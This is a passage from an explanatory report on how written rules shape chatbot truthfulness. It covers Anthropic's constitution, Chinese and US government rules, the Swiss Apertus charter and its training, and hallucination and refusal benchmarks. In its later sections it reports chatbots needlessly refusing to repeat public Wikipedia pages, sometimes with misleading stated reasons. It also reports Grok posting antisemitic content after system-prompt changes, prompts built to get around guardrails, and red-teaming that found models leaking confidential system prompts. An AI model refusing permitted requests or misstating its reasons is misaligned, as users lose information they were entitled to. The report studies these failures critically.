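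### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's behaviour specification, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers its general-access Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. OpenAI relies mainly on rules, whereas Anthropic mostly describes the character it wants Claude to have and gives its reasons. Mowshowitz thinks the October update widened this difference.

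The constitution has a short list of hard constraints, which Claude must never violate, whatever anyone instructs. Honesty is not on the list, but Anthropic wants it to work almost as if it were. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and both the constitution and the Model Spec rule out even white lies. Evans and colleagues call this kind of standard honesty rather than truthfulness, so a model with a false belief could meet it and still misinform users.

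Anthropic partly fills this gap by requiring Claude's confidence to match the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. Such a rule might have let a model say in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. But a model that misjudges the studies could also contradict sound official advice, and the rule includes no outside check on the model's judgment. On contested political questions, Claude should present the main views fairly and usually keep its own opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly.

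Anthropic would allow less than OpenAI in Fred's case. A company may give Claude another name and have it decline to reveal which model the product uses, but Claude should not deny being Claude. The two documents are closer on the leaflet, and neither relies on honesty to decide whether a model may write propaganda for someone else. Anthropic applies its honesty standard only to sincere assertions, so a persuasive text the user requested doesn't count as a lie. Whether Claude should write it depends on the likely harm and benefit, and on the usage policy.

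### Rules from governments

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A draft from that April would have required all generated content to be true and accurate. The final version only requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, which they can actually do. The same article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids "false and harmful information". It also forbids content that incites subversion or harms the country's image, which can include true statements. A technical standard of February 2024 added that a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of a set of permitted ones.

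In the 2025 comparison, only the models from DeepSeek and Alibaba refused to set out the arguments for a position. All the refusals concerned topics sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues reached Alibaba's model through a Google cloud service, so its refusals probably came from training and not from a filter on a Chinese website. If so, people outside China who build on the model inherit the restrictions. NewsGuard has separately audited Chinese chatbots for another problem, false claims that favour Beijing.

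The US government sets conditions on the language models it buys. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, established two principles for these models. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build in ideological judgments. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that relies largely on disclosure. Agencies must ask sellers for documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model was built and tested, and for a way for users to report bad answers.

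The truth-seeking principle combines a rule about truth with one about method, and OpenAI and Anthropic could accept most of it without changing their own documents. The neutrality principle is harder to apply consistently, because the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. The government thereby takes a side in a political dispute while telling models to stay out of such disputes. The order covers only federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to adjust it for both.

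Officials can also influence which models are available without making a rule. At a Senate hearing in autumn 2025, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Google's open model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that language models sometimes hallucinate, she replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Google withdrew consumer access to Gemma the next day. Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, presents this as one of several cases in which officials use regulation, threats or public shaming to influence what chatbots tell people.

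Blackburn had good reason to complain, because the stories were false and protecting reputations is one of the legitimate aims in Article 19. Google also said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool, so it may have had its own reasons to withdraw it. But the withdrawal removed Gemma's accurate answers along with the defamatory ones, and no court or published rule had established that this was proportionate. Defamation law could have addressed those stories without affecting the rest of the service.

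### Whether rules should forbid falsehood

One argument for rules against falsehood is that companies are better able than users to check answers. Most of the terms that EU DisinfoLab reviewed leave fact-checking to users, yet people often ask whether a vaccine affects fertility because they can't assess the studies themselves. A company can check the evidence once for everyone who will ask. Written rules also let outsiders test whether a model follows them. OpenAI, for example, says its Model Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A refusal doesn't silence anyone either, since the campaigner can still write the leaflet without help. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama themselves acknowledge that companies have their own freedom of expression to determine the content they provide.

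Opponents reply that whoever decides what is false may be mistaken or under pressure. The claim that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory is much harder to judge than the claim about infertility, but a company that fears blame has an incentive to suppress both. Because a few companies serve hundreds of millions of people, one wrong decision can keep a view from many of them. Telling people to write without a model also becomes less realistic as companies build models into search engines, email and word processors.

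The case for having few such rules draws on the same human-rights standard. A government may not ban information simply because it is false, and freedom of expression covers satire and honest misreadings of events. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues fear that vague rules lead companies to block lawful speech. People may want the best arguments for a view they reject, for example to answer a relative who holds it. The 2024 report adds that a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked, while a social media post is public from the start. Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, has argued that companies can better resist government demands to remove legitimate speech if their policies follow human-rights standards. OpenAI shares some of this outlook. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore, debate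 and create without arbitrary restrictions.

These arguments mostly concern what users ask a model to write, and they are much weaker against rules about what it tells people as fact. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that a model asked whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory may give the most reliable information or the range of views available. Their position is compatible with a rule requiring accurate answers to factual questions. The point about small audiences is also weaker than it looks, because a user can print a thousand copies of what the model writes.

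A narrow rule against the leaflet might pass the human-rights test. Public health is a legitimate aim, and a company could define precisely what it forbids, such as false medical claims written for distribution as fact. The company would still have to show that no milder measure would protect health equally well. One milder measure would be to let the model describe the claims about vaccines and fertility and explain what the studies found, but decline to produce a leaflet that readers would take for medical advice.

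## How a written rule becomes model behaviour

A written rule affects a model only if the developer trains the model to follow it or the operator puts it in the system prompt. Companies that publish their rules seldom publish their training data and code, so outsiders can rarely trace a rule from the document to the finished model. They can do so with Apertus, whose developers published the rules, data, code and weights. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

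### The charter and the questions it applies to

The rules are in the Swiss AI Charter, which is just over two pages long and has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they based the charter on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Article 2, "Knowledge and Reasoning Standards", calls for verified facts and sound reasoning, and Article 4 is about preventing harm. Others cover professional advice, group decisions and keeping humans in control.

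The developers trained Apertus on the charter only through controversial prompts, apart from 226 sample questions and answers in an earlier stage. They sorted the prompts with Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A prompt counted as controversial if the answer depended on a person's ideological commitments. Technical, factual and mathematical prompts with one right answer counted as standard. The final collection had about 381,000 standard prompts and 73,000 controversial ones.

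The boundary between the two groups is unclear. When the developers checked the sorting against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, it matched 73 percent of them. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the items.

A question's group determines how training scores the answers to it. Whether COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility is a factual question with one right answer, but it is also part of a political dispute, so it could be placed in either group. In the standard group, the answers are scored without the charter by a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. It learned from 26 million comparisons curated jointly by people and AI systems. As a result, the charter's article on verified facts has little direct influence on how Apertus learns to answer most factual questions. The scores for those answers depend on predicted preferences,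 with the usual bias towards confident answers.

### Scoring answers against the charter

For each controversial prompt, an early version of Apertus writes ten reference answers. Five other models write more answers, using prompts that give them various personas, including one based on the charter. Qwen3-32B then judges the answers. It receives the whole charter, the question and one answer, with an instruction to reply only with a rating from 1 to 9.

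The judge assigns a probability to each number, and the score is the average weighted by those probabilities. If it puts 60 percent on 7 and 40 percent on 8, the score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. The judge then compares the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

A score of 7.4 might be ordinary on one question and rare on another. Training therefore uses the answer's rank among the ten reference answers, called the quantile reward:

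R_q(x, y) = (1/10) Σⱼ 1[R(x, yⱼ) ≤ R(x, y)]

Here x is the question, y is the answer, R is the judge's score and the yⱼ are the ten reference answers. The bracket equals 1 when a reference answer scores no higher than y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference answers score 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8. An answer that scores 7.4 does at least as well as eight of the ten, so its reward is 0.8.

Training makes answers with high rewards more likely than before this stage and the rest less likely. The cutoff depends on a setting that limits how far the model can move from its earlier version. With the average value that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report, the cutoff works out to a reward of about 0.9. The answer in the example would therefore become less likely, and only answers that match or beat at least nine of the ten would become more likely.

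When the reward is based on rank, the best of ten poor answers still gets the full reward. The answers from the five other models reduce this problem, because some are better than anything the early Apertus would write.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, also receives no documents to check an answer against, so it can recognise a false statement only if its training covered the point. The developers tested it by having it make a good answer worse, step by step, and checking whether its scores fell in the same order. This shows that the judge detects deliberate damage, but not whether Swiss readers would apply the charter the same way. The judge also wrote some of the answers that it scored. In the 2025 free-speech comparison, a larger model from the same family refused some requests on topics sensitive in China, so the judge's scores on those topics would need a separate check.

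Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, wrote in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a set of slides from May 2026, that the developers train the behaviour of Apertus "without direct human feedback". The people who wrote the charter influence the model only through the judge's reading of it.

### What the survey of Swiss residents showed

After writing the charter, the developers asked the public about it. They recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, an online panel, and a research laboratory at ETH Zurich, and used the answers of the roughly 88 percent who passed an attention check. Each participant saw the 11 articles one at a time, in random order, and rated whether chatbots should follow them on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

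Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that, on average, 97.3 percent of the answers that took a side were favourable, although their figures for the separate articles average 96.4 percent. Both figures exclude neutral and unsure answers; with those included, about 91 percent of answers were favourable. Support was lowest, at 92.6 percent of answers that took a side, for the article under which the model should educate people without giving licensed professional advice.

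In a second task, participants ranked the articles by importance. "Knowledge and Reasoning Standards" came first by a wide margin, and human agency and preventing harm also ranked high. Group decisions, long-term thinking and handling conflicts between values came near the bottom.

The survey shows that no article was widely rejected. The ranking is more informative than the approval rates because participants could not put everything first. It suggests that they care more about facts and reasoning than about most of the charter's other aims.

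However, hardly anyone opposes verified facts in general. A person who believes that vaccines cause infertility and a person who doesn't can both approve of Article 2, and each may expect the chatbot to agree with them. Participants also evaluated each article separately, so we don't know what they would want when two articles conflict. They saw no answers from Apertus, so they approved only the text of the articles, not how the judge applies it.

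Participants also couldn't add or reword rules, whereas members of the public could propose rules in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. A small sample from an online panel and a university laboratory can't establish Hernández-Cano and colleagues' conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey also included nobody outside Switzerland, so these values may be just as common in other countries.

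The developers planned to invite other institutions, communities and stakeholders to help refine the charter. They do not seem to have done so by the release of Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), a post by the organisation that runs a public chatbot on Apertus, reports a new name, the Apertus Charter, but no revision. The official announcement, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, doesn't mention the charter. In Schlag's slides two months earlier, the charter still reflected the team's own "current view" of how AI models should behave.

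### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The new version can process images and audio, and it has an optional thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The developers also replaced their method of training on the charter. Xu, Turki and colleagues describe the new method's two stages in *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

In the first, general stage, a judge scores several answers to the same prompt, and training favours the best over the worst. In one part of this stage, used only for the 70B model, the judge scored truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately. In the part used for both models, it scored only helpfulness, because the developers had found that the four scores mostly rose and fell together and using one was faster. A separate truthfulness score would matter most in the exceptions, where an answer looks helpful but is false.

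In the second stage, the model answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model uses the charter to write feedback on how the answer could follow it more closely. The program then adds this feedback to the original prompt and recalculates the probability of each word in the same answer. Words that conflict with the feedback tend to become less probable. Training moves the model towards producing these new probabilities from the prompt alone.

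In effect, the model with the feedback acts as a teacher for the same model without it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that this needs no separate teacher model or reward model. Unlike a number from 1 to 9, written feedback can also identify the sentence at fault.

This charter stage used 8,354 prompts about safety and values and took two hours. Only the released 8B model includes it. The 70B model became worse at mathematics in early trials, so the developers left the stage out of that model's release. They later traced the problem to mismatched settings. With those corrected, the stage raised the 70B model's score on a test of charter alignment by 2.4 percent and lowered its chat score by 1.2 percent. In July, Public AI's main chat link led to the 70B model, so people who used the link got answers from a model without this stage.

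The general stage had a much larger effect. It raised the charter scores of the 8B and 70B models by 22.5 and 21.3 points, although its judge did not score answers against the charter. Much of the charter apparently describes what a well-trained assistant does anyway, so a high charter score is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from the charter.

### Rules in the system prompt

The developers of Apertus also recommend a system prompt for chatbots that includes a summary of the charter. An operator can rewrite or delete this prompt in minutes. New weights take much longer to reach users. In *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's official description, Swiss AI promises updated weights at least twice a year, and people who run their own copy have to download them.

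This speed helps when a rule needs correcting, but it also lets a bad rule reach every user at once. This happened several times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users discovered that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

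In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

The third incident followed changes that xAI itself had made. In early July, it added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line and later apologised. It mostly blamed other instructions, active for about 16 hours, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to echo extremist users.

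The condition that claims be well substantiated did not prevent any of this, because a system prompt includes no check on whether a claim has support. The July incident also shows that the effect of a few lines is hard to predict, since the instruction to match a post's tone sounds harmless. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders find such lines only if the published version is complete and current.

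Models may also fail to follow a prompt that nobody has tampered with. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), Otroshi Shahreza found that Apertus 1.5 and some other open models often broke confidentiality rules in their system prompts.

### How closely models follow their rules

In February 2025, OpenAI published early results on how well its models followed the Model Spec. It tested them on difficult prompts for each principle, which models generated and experts reviewed. Its newer models did significantly better than its best system of May 2024. OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to better training, but thought that changes to the rules might explain some of it. It still saw "significant room for growth". OpenAI was testing its own models against its own rules, but it released the prompts, so outsiders can repeat the test.

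A model can do well on the kinds of prompts its developers worked with and less well on others. To check for this, Xu and colleagues set aside some tests that they never used to choose between versions of Apertus. Over the post-training stages after the first, the 8B model's average rose by 7.7 points on the tests that guided development, but by only 3.5 points on the tests set aside. For the 70B model, the gains were 9.0 and 3.2 points. These averages cover many abilities, not only rule-following, and the two sets of tests may differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

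The gains carried over better to thinking mode. The general stage that favoured the best answers never used thinking mode, but it raised the two models' averages in that mode by 4.2 and 6.6 points, close to their gains without thinking.

The smaller model scored better on the charter but not on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 8B model scored 56.6 percent in the first version of Apertus and 56.2 percent in version 1.5. This was one of two reported tests on which it failed to improve. The 70B model, which skipped the charter stage, improved on every reported test. The difference doesn't show that the charter stage harmed accuracy, because the two models also differed in size and in other training.

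Otroshi Shahreza's study included a more specific accuracy test, on an episode of Swiss history. From 1926 to 1973, a programme called Kinder der Landstrasse took about 600 children of the Yenish minority from their families. The Swiss government has described this as a crime against humanity. Otroshi Shahreza asked the models open questions about the programme in six languages, without a system prompt, and checked the replies for the key facts. The 8B model failed the check in 75 percent of its replies and the 70B model in 22 percent.

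The wording of the question made a large difference. When the question used the programme's official name, which called it "relief work", most models described a children's charity. When the question asked what had happened to Yenish children, the 8B model mostly described the forced removals, so it had learned the facts but did not state them when given the misleading name. This was also the model that had gone through the charter stage, so training on a charter that calls for verified facts did not ensure that the model would state facts it had learned.

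Size explains only part of the gap. EuroLLM 9B, an open European model only slightly larger than the smaller Apertus, failed in 28 percent of its replies. The test covered one episode, with only 72 replies from each model, so it is weak evidence of how the models handle history in general. But it shows that a model can misrepresent a well-documented event even when its rules require accuracy.

Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for residents' questions about the city. According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Liip found that version 1.5 followed instructions better than the first version and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But version 1.5 still did worse than commercial models on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the sources support every part of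 an answer.

Swiss AI warns that Apertus can produce inaccurate text, and it supplies no filter for the output. An operator that wants guardrails, like those in GOV.UK Chat, has to add them. The operator is also responsible for the documents the model receives. In Liip's tests, one answer about Zurich's population was wrong partly because the search system had not selected the most recent source, a fault that training Apertus more closely on its charter would not have fixed.

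## Refusing, abstaining and correcting

A chatbot may decline to answer, as Apertus sometimes did in Liip's tests, because a rule forbids it (a refusal) or because the model is too unsure (an abstention). It can also make a correction, which is an answer that identifies a claim, or an assumption in the question, as false and explains why.

### Responses to a mistaken question

A Minnesotan might ask a chatbot on 20 October, "Now that registration has closed, how do I sign up for next year?" Voters there can still register at the polling place on 3 November.

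If the operator has banned election questions, the chatbot might say that it can't discuss elections, then link to the state's election office. The refusal contains nothing false, but the user still thinks registration has closed and so has little reason to open the link before next year.

An unsure model might reply that it doesn't know whether registration has closed in Minnesota and that the user should check before Election Day. This abstention is more useful than the refusal because it casts doubt on the mistaken assumption that registration has closed. Expressing uncertainty only about next year's dates would not help.

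A correction would tell the user that they can still register on 3 November, and where. The user needs this information to vote this year, but the model has to be right about both the law and the user's state. A Kentuckian who asked the same question would be right that registration has closed, and a model that told them otherwise would send them to the polls when they couldn't vote.

A correction is best when the model has good evidence that a question's premise is false, and an abstention is best otherwise. Refusals suit requests where even an accurate response could do harm, such as instructions for making a poison, or where the user wants a text to deceive others. They are a crude way to prevent errors, because a ban on a topic also blocks the answers the model would have got right. An operator may still reasonably choose a ban if the model often gets a topic wrong and is no less confident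 when it does.

### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Models abstain too rarely partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

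This kind of grading can favour a much less reliable model. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. o4-mini ranks first by right answers, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

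Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold, *t*, between 0 and 1. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

E = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

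The denominator is always positive, so answering beats "I don't know" exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

If *t* is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60 percent confident of a registration deadline, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Ordinary grading has no penalty (*t* = 0), so the 60 percent guess would have an expected score of 0.6 points.

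Ideally, the threshold would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it would be higher for a voting deadline than for a film's release date. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on who uses the model and for what. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. The operator of a public chatbot knows more about its users and could choose a threshold for each topic.

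They also want such penalties added to the mainstream tests. Tests for hallucination already exist, but a model that does well on them can still fall behind on all the others, where guessing raises scores.

The rule helps only if the model is well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70 percent of the days when a good forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain. A model that is 80 percent confident of answers that are right only 60 percent of the time will answer when *t* is 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Base models are often well calibrated, but later training can weaken this. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

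A model can be well calibrated even if it has learned little. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration helps less when nothing in the model's information signals an error. If every page that a chatbot retrieves gives Arizona's superseded deadline for fixing a signature, the chatbot can reasonably assign that deadline high confidence, and it will answer whatever the confidence threshold.

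### How often leading models guess

One widely reported test, *AA-Omniscience*, already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The models answer from memory, without search tools. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one and an abstention scores zero, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

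The test also has a "hallucination rate", for which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this formula:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 percent, although only 10 percent of its responses are false.

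This rate varies widely among the leading models of late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

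A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model the best source of facts, since a model that never answered anything would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79 percent of its responses right, and a net score of 67. About 12 percent of its responses must therefore be wrong, a hallucination rate of a little over half. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 percent right and between 4 and 5 percent wrong, so Fable gives many more correct answers but also more than twice as many false ones.

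Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a false answer. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable leads 67 to 54. With a penalty of 3, they would be nearly level, with roughly 43 for Fable and 45 for Carbon. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90 percent confidence, Fable would fall to about −29 and Carbon would still have about 18. Neither model took the test under these heavier penalties, though, and either might abstain more if the instructions stated them.

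Developers can reduce guessing without losing correct answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was 4 points higher. But the rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, and both the hallucination rate and accuracy increased from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent, which fits Kalai and colleagues' point that a model doesn't need broad knowledge to detect its own limits.

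### NewsGuard's monitor of live chatbots

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, and their searches may turn up false stories. NewsGuard tests how these chatbots handle false claims that are already spreading online. For each edition of its AI False Claims Monitor, it chooses ten claims and writes three prompts about each. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes these as a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around guardrails. Testing ten chatbots therefore produces 300 responses. NewsGuard classifies each response as a false claim, a debunk or a non-response, which includes both refusals and abstentions.

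Chatbots' non-responses fell from 31 percent to 0 between August 2024 and August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), while the false-claim rate, the share of all responses that state the tested falsehood as true, rose from 18 to 35 percent. NewsGuard sees this as a trade-off, because once the chatbots could search the web, they stopped declining questions about the news and began to repeat what they found on unreliable sites, including some that Russian disinformation operations had set up.

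Fewer non-responses explain only part of the increase, unless the chatbots had been declining much harder questions than the ones they answered. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69 percent of the prompts and gave false answers to 18 percent of all prompts, so about 26 percent of their answers (18/69) were false. If they had begun to answer everything and made errors at the same rate, the false-claim rate would have risen from 18 to 26 percent, about half of the actual increase. To account for all of it, they would have had to give false answers to about 55 percent of the prompts they used to decline. This is possible, because cautious chatbots may decline the questions they are most likely to get wrong. The two audits used different claims, so the figures can't settle the matter.

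A chatbot can answer every prompt and still make few errors. All ten chatbots tested in August 2025 answered every prompt, but Inflection's Pi repeated false claims in 57 percent of its responses and Perplexity in 47 percent. Claude and Google's Gemini had the lowest rates. Claude's had not changed from a year earlier, while Gemini's had risen from 7 to 17 percent. Axios also reports that some chatbots mistook Russian imitations of established publications for the originals.

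The choice of months also makes a large difference. In June 2025, 94 of 330 responses (28 percent) repeated a false claim, according to NewsGuard (2025). NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20 percent, and the figure a month later was 35 percent. The monitor's first edition, published in July 2024, had found 30 percent, so comparing it with the July 2025 edition would show a fall of a third. Each edition tests only ten claims, so one claim that most chatbots repeat can move the average by several points.

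The monitor became quarterly in 2026. For January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a false-claim rate of more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots. That rate is lower than in August 2025 and almost the same as in June 2025, so it doesn't establish a trend. In May, NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots on ten more claims but left the overall rate out of its public summary. In a separate NPR and NewsGuard test on foreign propaganda, chatbots mostly debunked the false claims.

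### When silence counts as failure

NewsGuard also calculates a broader "fail rate", which counts both non-responses and false claims as failures. By that measure the chatbots improved, from 49 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. NewsGuard (2025) explains this in the text of its press release, but writes in the subtitle that the "average fail rate doubles".

Kalai and colleagues' rule can also be applied to these audits, with 1 point for a debunk, nothing for a non-response and a penalty for a false claim:

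| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunks | 51% | 65% | 2025 |
| Non-responses | 31% | 0% | Depends on the question |
| False claims | 18% | 35% | 2024 |
| False claims among answered prompts | 26% | 35% | 2024 |
| Fail rate | 49% | 35% | 2025 |
| Net score, penalty of 1 | 33 | 30 | 2024 |
| Net score, penalty of 3 | −3 | −40 | 2024 |

The chatbots of 2025 score higher than the older, more cautious ones only if the penalty for a false claim is less than about 0.8 points. Someone who values a debunk highly and would check a doubtful answer might accept a penalty that low. For a public service whose users tend to trust it and act on its answers, the older chatbots would have been the better choice.

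The same issue affects comparisons between chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond on subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

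Those combined figures don't show which group repeated falsehoods more often. Suppose the Western chatbots repeated false claims in 20 percent of responses and declined to answer in 4 percent, while the Chinese ones repeated them in 18 percent and declined in 35 percent. The fail rates would be 24 and 53 percent, as in the audit, but the Chinese chatbots would have repeated falsehoods less often.

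Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense in a test of whether chatbots correct propaganda, because a refusal leaves a person who asks whether a piece of Chinese propaganda is true no better informed. It makes less sense for NewsGuard's malicious prompts. If a user asks for an article that presents a false claim as fact, like the leaflet about vaccines and infertility, refusing is a reasonable response, but it raises the fail rate as much as writing the article would.

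NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It supplies data that AI companies use to train models and build guardrails, so alarming findings help sell its products. That is a reason to check which measure a headline uses, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. NewsGuard also chooses the claims and writes the prompts, all of which concern known falsehoods. A third of the prompts are deliberate attempts to defeat the chatbot's safeguards. A false-claim rate of 35 percent therefore doesn't mean that a third of chatbots' answers to ordinary questions about the news are false.

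### Needless refusals

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured how much accurate information refusals withhold, which tests built on false claims can't show. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, they asked models to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and the death penalty, and repeated the requests every two weeks in the summer of 2025. A refusal protected hardly anyone, because the prompt itself contained the text and anyone can read it online.

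The models refused few of these requests: 1.2 percent for GPT-5, about 2.6 percent for DeepSeek and 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without those, both models refused a little over 1 percent, so most of GPT-5's apparent improvement came from fewer complaints about length. The stated reason was also doubtful, because GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long but repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases.

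GPT-5 sometimes justified a refusal with a reason that would suit an abstention. It refused to repeat the page "Tech bro", saying it could not verify the page's recent claims about real people. But repeating a text on request doesn't mean vouching for it, and GPT-5 repeated many other pages about events after its training. A user could easily take the refusal as a warning that the page is unreliable.

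Guardrails can also cause needless refusals. Dai and colleagues ran the same pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter for harmful text, which flagged 2.4 percent of them. More than four fifths of the flags were for violence. One flagged passage described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, so a filter this sensitive to violence also blocks history and news.

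Refusal rates were low on average but much higher on some topics. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the pages on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent. When a Chinese chatbot declined to respond in NewsGuard's audit, it at least avoided repeating propaganda. But these pages were encyclopedia accounts of subjects such as censorship, so DeepSeek's refusals kept ordinary information from the user.

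All these rates exclude replies in which a model appeared to comply but removed or replaced part of the text. Such replies can be worse for the user than an open refusal, which makes it clear that something is missing.

Refusals can also change without announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection.

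The abortion figure depends on just two pages, and a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Dai and colleagues therefore ran several prompts another 100 times each on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also increased. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. So an audit that sends each prompt only once can miss a refusal that most users would encounter.

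## Rules written with a sample of the public

When a company trains its model to refuse questions about abortion, it makes that choice for everyone who uses the model. Since 2023, AI companies and at least one government have asked samples of the public to help make such choices. The participants' influence varied widely.

### Four degrees of influence

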